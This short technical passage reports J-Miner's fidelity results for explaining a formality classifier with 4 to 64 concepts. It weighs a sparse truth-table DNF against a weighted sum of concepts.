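In J-Miner's results for formality, fidelity is 92.3% with four concepts, 95.3% with 16, and 96.5% with both 32 and 64. Four concepts give a truth table with 16 rows and an average of 150 construction texts per row. Using 16 concepts raises fidelity by three percentage points, but at least 96% of the rows then have no construction texts. For a truth-table DNF, four concepts are the better choice unless those three points are essential. A weighted sum can use all 16 concepts without depending on a full table.
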